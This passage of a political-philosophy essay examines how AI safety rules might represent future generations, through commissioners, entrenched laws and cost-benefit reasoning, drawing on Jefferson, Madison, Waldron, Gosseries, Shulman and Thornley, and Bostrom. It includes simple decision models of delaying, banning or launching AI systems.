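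The all-subjected principle also poses a problem for supporters of entrenchment. If Magaña and González-Ricoy are right, an entrenched safety rule that later courts enforce subjects later people to our will, whereas a failure to regulate AI might harm them without subjecting them to it. Beckman's *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023) distinguishes people's power to take part in decisions about law and policy from their power to determine the rules of the political framework. An entrenched rule changes that framework for people who had no part in writing the rule.

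### Accountability

Unlike a politician who ignores her constituents, a commissioner who ignores people born in 2150 does not risk being voted out by them. Setälä calls ignoring future people negligence, which is a problem of motivation, and distinguishes it from misrepresentation, which is getting their interests wrong. She expects negligence to be worst where future people's welfare requires a sacrifice from the living. People who appear only as statistics, without names or faces, are also easy to neglect. A commissioner under pressure from AI companies might quietly stop objecting to weak safety tests, and the future people put at risk could not complain.

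Living people can hold the commissioner to account instead. Parliament can question her, and a court can check that she has stayed within her powers. Citizens have sued governments over climate policy on behalf of future generations, and they could also sue a negligent commissioner if the law allowed it. Under Tyler John's scheme, later assemblies would set their predecessors' pensions after seeing some of the results of their decisions.

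The more a representative of future generations depends on present voters, however, the more likely she is to share their impatience. Tremmel (2021), in *The Four-Branches Model of Government*, opposes electing such officials because candidates would have to court the same voters as other politicians. He wants the office to be as far removed from electoral pressure as possible, but that also weakens the usual means of controlling it.

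One compromise is to hold an appointed representative accountable for how she works and leave the substance of her decisions to her. She could serve a fixed term, publish her reasons and disclose her meetings with AI companies. We already treat judges roughly this way. These rules would expose laziness and corruption, but not bad judgment about the next century.

Some other independent bodies are easier to judge by their results. A central bank with an inflation target of 2% publishes its results every month, and after a few years anyone can see whether it has failed. A commissioner who guards against AI catastrophe has no such figure. If her term passes without a disaster, she may have prevented one, or there may never have been much danger. If a disaster does happen, it may be too late for anyone to dismiss her, and after extinction no one would be left to complain. Tremmel quotes the philosopher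 Hans Jonas, who wrote that by the time future people can complain, "we, the culprits, will no longer be there".

### Claims that nobody can contradict

Setälä gives most weight to the fact that future people, unlike many living people without a vote, cannot contradict those who claim to speak for them. Before women won the vote, for example, they could still write pamphlets attacking the men who claimed to know what women wanted. This check, which she calls discursive accountability, works badly for marginalised groups and not at all for the unborn. Politicians can say that future generations need a habitable planet, which hardly anyone would dispute, but they can also say that those generations need their ancestors' customs preserved or their nation's empire restored. No one can establish which of these claims future people would endorse.

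Commissioners for future generations could claim to speak for them while supporting opposite AI policies. One might believe that advanced AI could well kill everyone and conclude that future people want development to stop, while another might believe that it will cure most diseases and conclude that they want it to go faster. Both could be sincere and well informed, but neither could have consulted future people. The choice of commissioner would then largely determine the policy. A government close to the AI industry could appoint someone who favours faster development, a government hostile to the industry could appoint someone who wants to stop it, and either could present its own programme as what future people want.

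In Israel, religious politicians suspected the commissioner for future generations, Shlomo Shoham, of promoting a secular vision of the country. Shoham replied that he only wanted to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith thinks this reply does not resolve the difficulty, because religious and secular people disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. He has the same doubt about offices that would protect only basic needs, since someone still has to decide what counts as a need and who should pay to meet it.

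The doubt is weaker for extinction and lock-in, which would close off nearly every choice anyone might want to preserve. But the commissioner would rarely face a simple choice between survival and extinction. More often, she would have to decide whether a small, disputed reduction in risk justified delaying a useful medical system by two years, and her own values would matter a great deal in that decision.

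One remedy, which Smith reports as a proposal by the philosopher Anja Karnein, is to appoint several commissioners, perhaps with separate responsibility for the near, medium and distant future. They could at least contradict one another, but Smith objects that they would still be a small group of socially privileged people. He would tie the office to deliberative mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries. Organisers choose members by lot, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, so that the group resembles the population. Members question experts and campaigners, discuss the evidence with facilitators' help and then make recommendations.

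Smith expects a group chosen by lot to be less likely to mistake one person's politics for the interests of future generations, because people from different backgrounds will have different ideas about what future people need. Smith also expects selection by lot to make it harder for powerful interests to control the result; the ancient Athenians used it partly to restrain powerful families. A mini-public could judge complaints that come to the office or choose which problems the office should tackle first. It could also have real power, as in Smith's example of Polish mayors who promised to carry out any recommendation that more than 80% of a citizens' assembly supported.

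Smith mentions AI only in passing, among technologies whose long-term dangers get too little attention, but his idea could easily apply to it. Before the commissioner in our example could oppose the repeal, she might have to persuade 100 randomly chosen citizens who had also heard from the companies that wanted it. If 80 of them agreed with her, opponents would find it harder to say that she was imposing a private opinion.

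This is a good answer to the worry about capture, though whoever chose the experts and framed the question would still have some influence. It does less to solve the problem that unborn people can't speak for themselves, because all the members are alive today. Setälä also favours such assemblies, but warns that members who share an interest in the present may reinforce one another's bias. She suggests asking some of them to play the part of future people and make the opposing case. She regards this as only an approximation of a real exchange between generations. Members playing this part can spot selfish arguments, but they can't report what future people will think.

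### Four powers and the mandate each needs

How much this matters depends on the commissioner's powers. Otten's master's thesis, *Strong External Representation of Future Generations*, describes a dilemma in which giving such an office more power makes it more effective but also seems to make it less legitimate. Most existing offices are fairly weak. Rose's later comparison of them, *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations* (2024), found that they can usually voice future people's interests but often lack the means to act when governments ignore them.

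A commissioner who only advises parliament needs almost no mandate. Anyone may tell parliament that repealing the licensing law would endanger future people, and the commissioner merely has a better platform for saying so. But the 160 members who want the repeal can disregard her report and go ahead.

The power to initiate laws needs a slightly stronger mandate, because it uses parliament's time and forces members to vote in public. Tremmel thinks an appointed office should have no stronger power than this. He writes that such offices "should be proposers, not preventers", and argues that they are compatible with democracy if and only if they cannot stop the legislature from making law. Parliament would treat the office's bills like motions from a cross-party group of members and could reject them by a simple majority. Tremmel hopes this would answer the charge of dictatorship by experts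 and avoid adding another body that can block decisions.

His proposal suits the period before any AI safety law exists, when the danger is that parliament will fail to act. A commissioner could table a licensing bill that no party wanted to sponsor. The proposal would be much less useful against a repeal, because she could propose the old law again but the same 160 members would vote it down.

A power to delay temporarily limits the majority, and Tremmel rules it out along with the veto. That seems too strict. If a delay lasts until the next election, living voters still decide, and the commissioner has only made them think about the question first. Authority from parliament should be enough for that. But the Hungarian commissioner, Sándor Fülöp, never used his power to suspend administrative decisions, partly because his staff was small and partly, as Smith reports, because he thought using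 it would turn an oversight body into a governing one.

With AI, the effect of a delay also depends on what it delays. If the repeal of a safety law is delayed by two years, the public goes without whatever benefits the law was preventing for two more years. But the same power could delay a new safety law, as Ekeli's sub-majority rules could, and if a company built the dangerous system the law was meant to prevent in the meantime, the delay would have had the effect of a veto. A commissioner who could delay only the weakening of existing protections would need less of a mandate than one who could delay any bill.

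A veto needs the strongest mandate, because it lets one unelected person permanently block a majority. Otten nevertheless defends a veto over laws that would seriously harm future generations. In his thesis, which is about the environment, he argues that leading theories of who belongs to the democratic public, including the all-affected principle, require future people to have a representative with real power. If that is right, excluding them makes a decision illegitimate. But the argument shows at most that future people are owed some power, not that this commissioner, whom they did not choose and cannot correct, is entitled to use it for them.

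An entrenched rule can block the same repeal without the appointed representative. If changing the licensing law took a two-thirds majority, the repeal would need 200 of the 300 votes, so the 140 members who opposed it could defeat it. Living voters elected all 140 and can remove them, so nobody needs a mandate from the unborn. The doubt is instead about the authority of the earlier parliament that set the threshold, whose members may all have left office by the time of the vote.

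## The objection that entrenched rules bind the people they are meant to protect

Suppose parliament set the two-thirds threshold in 2030 to protect people not yet born. In 2070, 160 of its 300 members vote to repeal the licensing law, but the repeal fails because it needs 200 votes. Nobody under 58 could vote when the threshold became law, and many of the people who now want to remove it are the ones parliament meant to protect. This is the dead-hand problem, the objection that entrenched rules subject later people to the will of earlier ones. Unlike the parliament of 2030, a commissioner who blocked the repeal could at least change her mind when the evidence changed.

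### Jefferson's nineteen years

The classic statement of the problem is the *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789). Jefferson believed that nobody had yet asked whether one generation may bind another. He argued from the principle that the earth belongs to the living "in usufruct", meaning that they may use it and enjoy its fruits without owning it. A man's rights over his land end when he dies. His heirs take it because their society's law gives it to them, and the same law can make them pay his debts. But no law stands above both a whole generation and its successor. Jefferson compared them to two independent nations, neither of which can legislate for the other.

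He then calculated how long a law can last. He imagined a generation whose members all turn 21 on the same day and die together 34 years later. At 21 they could bind themselves for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he asked instead when most of the adults who made a decision would be dead. Using a mortality table by the naturalist Buffon, he described a society with 23,994 births a year and 348,417 people over 21. Half of those adults would be dead after 18 years and eight months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and law expires after 19 years, and that enforcing it for longer is "an act of force and not of right".

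On this view, the threshold set in 2030 would lapse in 2049, or somewhat later with modern lifespans. The licensing law would lapse too, since Jefferson objected to perpetual laws as well as perpetual constitutions. He expected the reply that later people can repeal a law they dislike, but he denied that a power of repeal is as good as an expiry date. Representation is unequal, factions take over assemblies, members accept bribes, and every proposal must pass various checks, so a law can survive even when most people want it gone. A supermajority requirement is designed to add to these obstacles. If the big AI companies came to like a licensing system that kept out smaller rivals, they would need the support of only 101 of the 300 members to preserve it.

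Jefferson's principle also counts against reckless AI development, although he was thinking mainly of public debt. Someone with a usufruct may pick the fruit but not cut down the orchard. Jefferson argued that if a man could use up several generations' income from his land, the land would belong to the dead. A generation that built an AI system able to enforce its makers' rules for centuries would do its successors a greater wrong of the same kind.

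### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1790), Madison raised mostly practical objections. A constitution that expired every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age. Each renewal would create factions, and the country might be left without a government for a while. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would expire with them. People would fight over what should replace the old laws, and property would lose value as the expiry date approached.

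Madison also objected on principle that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state. They inherit it with improvements that the dead have made, and they owe something in return. If a nation borrows to repel an invasion whose effects would last for generations, it can fairly ask later taxpayers to share the cost. Madison thought the United States had taken on its own debt mainly for the benefit of posterity. He argued that the burden on later people should not exceed the benefits they had received from earlier people.

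An AI safety rule could pass this test, since protection from a catastrophe is worth a lot of inconvenience. But suppose that by 2070 engineers can show that a kind of system the rule restricts is safe. The people of 2070 have already benefited from the earlier caution, and keeping the restriction gives them nothing more, so Madison's argument would give them no reason to keep accepting it.

Madison also argued that people tacitly agree to the laws they inherit if they do not object. Without tacit agreement, he thought, even majority rule would bind nobody who came of age after its adoption. This is a problem for Jefferson, because new voters come of age every year and would spend up to 19 years under laws they had no part in making. But the argument gives little support to entrenchment, because silence is evidence of agreement only if people could have changed the law by objecting. The 160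 members who voted for repeal in 2070 also did object.

The two countries Jefferson had in mind, France and the United States, took different approaches. Tremmel (2019) recounts in *Whose constitution?* that a French draft constitution of 1793 declared that one generation may not subject future generations to its laws, but the draft never took effect. Americans kept a constitution that is notoriously hard to change, since an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states.

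### Ulysses and the locked library

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raises an objection that applies even if everyone who made the rule is still alive. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he points out that citizens disagree in good faith about what rights people have. A majority vote gives each citizen's view the same weight, while an entrenched bill of rights gives extra weight to the view that prevailed when it was written. Waldron was not writing about AI, but people disagree similarly about acceptable risk. The parliament of 2030 might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe intolerable, while that of 2070 might accept it in return for a cure for dementia. Neither need be foolish or weak-willed, but the two-thirds threshold favours the 2030 parliament's view because it voted first.

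Defenders of entrenchment usually describe it as a form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own later choices on purpose. The social theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The ropes protect his considered judgment from a madness he can foresee. A country might likewise foresee that an arms race or a stock market boom will tempt it to scrap its AI safety law, and entrench the law while it is calm.

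Waldron replies with the story of Bridget, who adopts a strict religious faith after much doubt. She locks up her library of theology and gives a friend the key, with instructions never to return it. Later her doubts come back and she asks for the key. Because Bridget is sober and thinking hard, a friend who refuses is taking sides in her argument with herself rather than protecting her judgment. A two-thirds requirement blocks repeal of the AI law whether members resemble Ulysses or Bridget. They may be panicking because a rival country has announced a new system, like Ulysses under the Sirens' spell, or they may have changed their minds after ten years of research, as Bridget did after further thought.

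The comparison with Ulysses is weaker still between generations, because Ulysses chose to be tied up and arranged for his crew to untie him once the ship had passed the island. Voters in 2070 who were born after 2030 did not choose the rules that bind them, and perhaps nobody arranged for their release. Tremmel accepts precommitment if each generation chooses it for itself, but he denies that one generation may bind the next. Elster himself became more sceptical, acknowledging in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often try to bind others rather than themselves.

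In 1988 the political theorist Stephen Holmes defended constitutional rules without relying on the comparison with Ulysses. He argued that they give people powers as well as limits, much as grammar lets people say things they could not say without it. Without settled rules for elections there would be no majority to obey, and each generation would have to rebuild its political institutions before it could decide anything. Holmes also pointed out that by restricting the next generation, the founders can stop it from selling a later one into slavery.

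This is a good reply to the dead-hand problem in cases of lock-in. If the voters of 2070 let a company build a system that could keep one regime in power forever, the voters of 2110 would have nothing left to decide. A rule from 2030 that prevented this would bind the voters of 2070 to protect those of 2110. Santos Campos describes an ancient rule of this kind, the oldest surviving Greek law on stone. To stop anyone's power from lasting, the citizens of Dreros barred a man who had served as *kosmos*, a high official, from holding the office again for ten years.

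Holmes's argument supports restricting a choice only if it would take choices away from others. It therefore does not support a law that keeps a safe medical system off the market in 2070, since that law does nothing for the voters of 2110. His argument would also have the parliament of 2030 decide between the interests of two later generations, both of which will probably know more about AI than that parliament did.

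### When rigidity is fair

Gosseries (2008), in *Constitutions and Future Generations*, calls constitutions double-edged swords because the clauses that protect future people from their predecessors also limit their sovereignty, or ability to live under rules they choose. He later distinguished three senses of generational sovereignty, including jurisdictional sovereignty, which is freedom from rules that other generations impose, and effective sovereignty, which is roughly the real power to govern. Gosseries (2016), in *Generational Sovereignty*, concluded that most of the proposed institutions for future people he considered would distribute effective sovereignty more fairly with only a small loss of jurisdictional sovereignty. He was not writing about AI, but supporters of a rule against lock-in can claim that it would likewise bring a large gain in effective sovereignty for a small loss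 of jurisdictional sovereignty.

Whether later generations are obliged to obey an entrenched rule is a separate question. The philosopher Alessandro Ferrara regards a constitution as the joint work of past, present and future generations, so no living generation may remake it as it pleases. Pellegrino (2025), in *Sovereignty Across Generations*, objects that this privileges the founders, who alone can define a country's political identity without having to respect anyone who came before. The founders of entrenched AI rules would also have the least experience of the technology.

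Gosseries (2025), in *Sovereignty across living generations*, argues that each living generation has full authority over the constitution it inherits. He gives two reasons. The first is that a later decision replaces an earlier one, just as a patient's new instructions to her doctors replace her old ones. The second is that if people should have a say in what affects them, as the all-affected principle holds, the dead should have none, because nothing we decide now can affect them in any significant way. This is awkward for supporters of entrenchment, whose own argument starts from the same principle. They use it to argue that the people of 2070 have a claim to be counted in 2030, but it also implies that the parliament of 2030 has no such claim by 2070.

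Gosseries still sees a use for rigid rules. A generation may bind itself, and it may have good reasons to respect the amendment procedures it inherits, because constant change takes time and resources and makes planning difficult. In an earlier article, *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014), he also looked for justifications of rigidity in what generations owe one another. But he rejects the idea that later people wrong the dead by changing the rules. On his view, the members voting in 2070 should set aside what their predecessors wanted and ask whether the two-thirds threshold is still useful, for example because it reassures foreign governments that the country will not suddenly join an AI race.

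Iñigo González-Ricoy has set out what would make a rigid clause for future generations legitimate, and he sees two separate problems. The clause may stop serving later people's interests as circumstances change, and even if it still serves them, they never agreed to it and cannot easily change it. Both problems are more awkward here than with other constitutional clauses, because lawmakers claim to act on behalf of the people they bind.

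Some of the remedies he considers solve only the problem of changing circumstances. Lawmakers can limit a clause to basic interests, which are unlikely to change, but later people still have no choice about it. Lawmakers can also write the clause as a general principle and leave courts to adapt it. Chile's constitution, for example, guarantees a right to live in an environment free from contamination. In 1997 the supreme court decided that this right also protected future generations, and stopped a project to log 270,000 hectares of forest. A clause requiring AI to remain under human control could develop in the same way, but unelected judges would then decide what it meant.

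González-Ricoy puts more weight on how a country adopts the clause. A convention of citizens drawn by lot could draft it with expert advice, and voters could approve it in a referendum with a minimum turnout. If the public has thought about the matter much harder than usual, the clause restrains politicians more than citizens, who can undo it through the same process. He contrasts this with the debt limit Spain added to its constitution in 2011. Parliament drafted it in August, when most people were on holiday, and held no referendum.

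Even a model convention leaves out people born later. González-Ricoy therefore suggests a compulsory convention at least once in every lifetime. The old clause would remain in force unless both the convention and a referendum agreed to change it. He rejects Jefferson's automatic expiry for clauses of this kind because governments and companies will not make long-term sacrifices for a rule that may soon vanish. He thinks a clause with no amendment procedure can hardly be legitimate by procedural standards, though he allows that very high stakes might outweigh this. Tremmel similarly proposes a commission on constitutional reform about every 25 years.

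That interval may suit forests and pensions, but it is very long for AI. A rule that defined dangerous systems by the computing power used to train them could be obsolete long before its first review, so AI rules would need much earlier reviews.

The record of unamendable clauses is also discouraging. Tremmel cites the legal scholar Yaniv Roznai, who found that 28% of 735 past and present constitutions contained at least one. Among constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% used such clauses to protect basic rights. The clauses more often protected the system of government, including several monarchies. Iran's 1979 constitution makes the Islamic character of the state unalterable, although most Iranians alive when Tremmel wrote had been born after its adoption. Others have used the power to make rules permanent to preserve themselves, which is a reason for caution about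 trusting one's own generation with it.

An AI rule that citizens could escape only by overthrowing the state would serve them badly, even though a determined people can always replace its constitution. Gosseries notes that the average written constitution lasts less than 20 years, close to Jefferson's figure. But Tremmel calls it cynical to tell later generations that they are free to revolt, because revolutions often lead to civil war and kill many people.

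### Correcting mistakes

In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue that markets and democracy, suitably adapted, are the best institutions for the far future, partly because democracies can correct mistakes. Voters can remove a government when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know the best policy in advance. Losing parties accept defeat because they can hope to win a later election. Goldstein and Salib think the ability to correct mistakes becomes more valuable when policy is more uncertain and bad decisions can last longer, and they expect both in a future with advanced AI. An entrenched rule written in 2030 would put one policy beyond easy correction just when lawmakers knew least about its effects.

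For similar reasons, Goldstein and Salib are wary of the "long reflection", a proposal that humanity should spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible. At a modest 3% annual growth, the economy would become more than 350 times larger in 200 years. To finish reflecting before such a change, a society would have to prevent that growth, and they wonder whether this would mean banning AI development. They suggest that liberal societies are already reflecting, through argument and elections, without halting growth.

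They also doubt that lock-in is as likely as many writers suppose. It would require a single institution with unchallenged military and economic power. Elections, separated powers and individual rights all work against this, and they see these ordinary safeguards as perhaps the most important protection against lock-in.

However, the argument from error correction holds only if voters survive the mistake and can still vote afterwards, which an irreversible AI catastrophe would prevent. If smaller warnings come first, voters can learn from them and tighten the law in time, but a country cannot rely on this when the first serious failure could be irreversible.

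Goldstein and Salib make an exception for rules that protect democracy. If AI systems could vote, anyone with enough computing power could in effect buy an election by creating millions of loyal voters. They suggest capping AIs' share of the vote or limiting how fast AIs can reproduce, and they think many such rules would probably have to be entrenched. Holmes's defence fits these rules well because they keep elections working for later voters, but it is much harder to apply to a general ban on powerful AI.

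In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) examine how states should govern digital technology and use it to govern. They argue that a decision is not fully legitimate if it prevents later people from contesting it, a condition that counts against both irreversible AI systems and unamendable rules. For example, a government might build an automated welfare or policing system so deeply into public services that its successors cannot practically remove it. Later citizens would then have to live with a choice they did not make. Engin and colleagues ask governments to act as stewards who hold authority in trust for present and future people, an idea that resembles Thompson's trusteeship.

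By this standard, no government should allow the release of a powerful AI system that nobody could later withdraw. Engin and colleagues do not discuss entrenched laws, but a clause that nobody could amend would also fail this standard. A legislature that took stewardship seriously would forbid such a release and give later generations a way to lift the ban.

Engin and colleagues also object that future people have not consented to present decisions about technology. This objection is less helpful, because future people have not consented to anything, including a decision to leave AI unregulated. It is more useful to compare how many options each decision would close off, and for how long. A parliament can vote to end a moratorium, even if it needs 200 members to do so, but no vote can recall a dangerous system after a company has published it and thousands of people have copied it.

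### Delay, ban and the risk of a stuck rule

In a hypothetical case, a new AI system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and waiting one period reveals whether it is. A safe system produces benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, while deploying an unsafe one causes a loss of 100. The government can allow deployment now, impose a delay that it can lift later, or ban the system permanently.

| Choice | Result if safe (80%) | Result if unsafe (20%) | Average result |
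|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deploy now | 20 | −100 | −4 |
| Liftable delay | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Permanent ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying now has an 80% chance of gaining 20 and a 20% chance of losing 100, so the average result is 16 − 20 = −4. A delay gives up the first period's benefit, but the government then lets the system go ahead only if it is safe. This gives an 80% chance of gaining 10, which is worth 8 on average. A permanent ban avoids the loss but also gives up all the benefits, so it is worth 0. The delay is the best choice, even though there is an 80% chance that it will prove unnecessary.

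A delay is justified if the chance that the system is unsafe, *p*, is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. Waiting loses 10 if the system is safe, or 10(1 − *p*) on average, and avoids a loss of 100 if it is unsafe, or 100*p* on average. Above 1 in 11, the loss avoided is greater than the loss from waiting. Deploying now is better than a permanent ban until *p* reaches 1 in 6, or about 17%. At 12%, for example, deploying now would be better than a permanent ban, but waiting would be better than either.

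A delay has to be required by law, and parliament might repeal an ordinary law too early, before anyone knows whether the system is safe. Suppose the probability of this is *q*. If it happens, companies deploy at once, and the average result falls from 8 to −4, a loss of 12. The average result under an ordinary law is therefore 8 − 12*q*.

Suppose an entrenched law always survives the waiting period, but with probability *s* it stays in force after the system has proved safe, because its opponents cannot find 200 votes. It then works like a permanent ban, and the average result falls from 8 to 0. The entrenched law is therefore worth 8 − 8*s*, which is better than the ordinary law when 8*s* is less than 12*q*, or *s* is less than 1.5*q*. If the ordinary law has a 20% chance of early repeal (*q* = 0.2), entrenchment is worthwhile only if *s* is below 30%.

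The figure of 1.5 depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, the figure would rise to 24, and even a law certain to get stuck would be better than an ordinary one with a 5% chance of early repeal. If the loss stayed at 100 but a safe system would bring benefits for 11 periods instead of two, the figure would fall to 0.15, because a stuck law would deprive people of ten periods of benefits. A long future therefore increases the harm from a stuck law as well as the harm from a catastrophe.

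The model assumes that waiting reveals the truth, but researchers may learn whether a system is safe only by building and testing it, which a strict law could prevent. It also treats *q* and *s* as independent, though a higher threshold for repeal would usually lower one and raise the other. It leaves out the possibility that a majority that repeals the law early has learned something its predecessors did not know, and that another country might deploy the system anyway.

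The model also adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Patients alive today might lose a treatment so that people born later are safer, and many people would refuse to put extinction on the same scale as a delayed benefit. The model gives no value to self-government either, so anyone who cares about each generation's freedom to choose its own laws would want *s* to be well below 1.5*q* before letting 140 members of parliament defeat 160.

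## The view that the interests of living people are enough

The 140 members who want to keep the licensing law could defend it without mentioning future generations, because an AI system that escaped human control would kill or subjugate the people who elected them. On this view, strict AI safety rules are like aircraft maintenance rules, which are justified by the passengers' own wish not to crash, without any appeal to their descendants.

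This argument avoids the problem of mandates, and it may persuade people who disagree about what we owe the future. Some philosophers think a law is legitimate only if the state can justify it to every reasonable person it governs, whatever their values. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that efforts against existential risks may pass this test, because those risks also threaten people alive today.

### What an ordinary cost-benefit test supports

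Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, work out what the United States should spend on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters if it treats them the way it already treats road accidents. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. For the risk over the next 100 years, they mostly use Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined chance of a catastrophe is at least 17% in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, each person would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

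The AI figure is the most speculative. Ord multiplied together a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20% chance that it would then cause an existential catastrophe. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. If human-level AI arrives soon, spreading the risk evenly over the century also understates the risk in the next decade.

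American agencies value safety by estimating what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Researchers ask people directly, or look at what they spend on bicycle helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. That $7 million is the value of a statistical life. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

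Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That would save 181,500 American lives on average, worth $1.27 trillion at $7 million each. Agencies discount future benefits, and at 7% a year for ten years the total falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefits to them alone would exceed the cost. On less cautious assumptions, the total benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

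The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine 1,000 worlds like ours and accept that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one.

Most of the money would go on pandemics, with up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, the AI share pays for itself if it lowers the decade's risk by only about 0.0015 percentage points. But research is much cheaper than forbidding companies to build a profitable technology. If a strict licensing law cost the American economy $3 trillion, it would have to cut the decade's risk by nearly 0.5 percentage points on the cautious assumptions, or by nearly 0.2 on the more generous ones. Ord's 10% for the century comes to about 1% a decade, so the law would have to remove roughly a fifth to a half of the whole AI risk. A good law might achieve this, but the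 case for the spending package doesn't show that it would.

Shulman and Thornley also posted *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Ord pointed out that their cost-benefit case would not hold in Britain. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and its government values a statistical life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the benefit would be about 25 times smaller. He added that a package that only just passes a cost-benefit test on average probably contains parts that fail it. Shulman and Thornley replied that their assumptions were deliberately cautious and that countries could share the cost.

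Ord's point about Britain gives living people a reason to want a treaty that doesn't depend on the interests of future generations. People around the world have a large interest in preventing an AI catastrophe, but a mid-sized country that restricts its own companies bears the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit. Each country would therefore prefer that the others do the restricting. A treaty that is hard to leave makes it harder for a country to act on that preference.

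### Why Shulman and Thornley leave the far future out

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists, too, to argue for catastrophe policy by appealing to the interests of living people. The best-known longtermist argument holds that extinction would be an overwhelming loss because it would prevent an enormous number of good lives. Many people reject that premise, and a government that acted on it would have to go much further than its citizens would tolerate. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from technologies that carried even a tiny risk, or build underground colonies whose residents could have no contact with the outside world. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley also list very cautious regulation of technology as a burden, since it could deprive living people of cures.

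Shulman and Thornley call a policy that costs far more than the present generation is willing to pay "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and maintain it. In their exchange with Ord, they say that they also think it would be wrong for a government to adopt such a policy, so entrenchment would not fully answer their objection even if it kept the policy in place. On that view, an entrenched rule that imposed heavy burdens against the majority's wishes would be worse than an ordinary one, because voters could not easily get it repealed.

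They think longtermists would lose little by accepting this limit, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and each further measure adds less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance that it causes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove half a percentage point. Early detection that halves the second chance would also remove half a point on its own, but it removes only a quarter of a point once the laboratories are safer.

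Some measures, such as refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund them according to what citizens are willing to pay out of concern for others, so the weight given to future people would depend on how much living people care about them. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges. In their view, longtermists could try to persuade citizens to give more, but should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

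Ord objected that voters also elect leaders to act on moral ideals, and that people admire leaders who acted ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. He also argued that concern for the future need not lead to extreme demands, since a longtermist can believe in limits on the sacrifices a government may impose. He is right that few longtermists propose anything like the extreme policy. Shulman and Thornley's better reply is that a cost-benefit test sets a point at which a government should stop, which these moderate views do not.

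### When the living would gain from haste

So far, living people and future generations have had the same interests. Their interests may differ if advanced AI would cure diseases, because people would then die while a rule delayed it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) if all that counts is the length and quality of their own lives. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. Waiting is dangerous too, since about 170,000 people die every day.

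In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching the system has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

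That model compares launching now with never launching, but a government could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the risk of launching today, *r* the yearly rate at which research reduces that risk, *m*<sub>0</sub> today's death rate and *m*<sub>1</sub> the death rate after a successful launch. Bostrom finds that the best waiting time is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln( *p*(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ),

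or zero if the formula gives a negative number. He sets *m*<sub>0</sub> at 1/40 and *m*<sub>1</sub> at 1/1,400. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, a 50% risk then justifies waiting about nine years, and a 20% risk about eight months. Below about 19%, it is best to launch at once.

Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, which makes them less eager to gamble for a very long life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes these results for people who discount future years at 3% a year:

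| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 29 years | Wait 76 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 11 years | Wait 16 years |
| 50% | Wait 7.5 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

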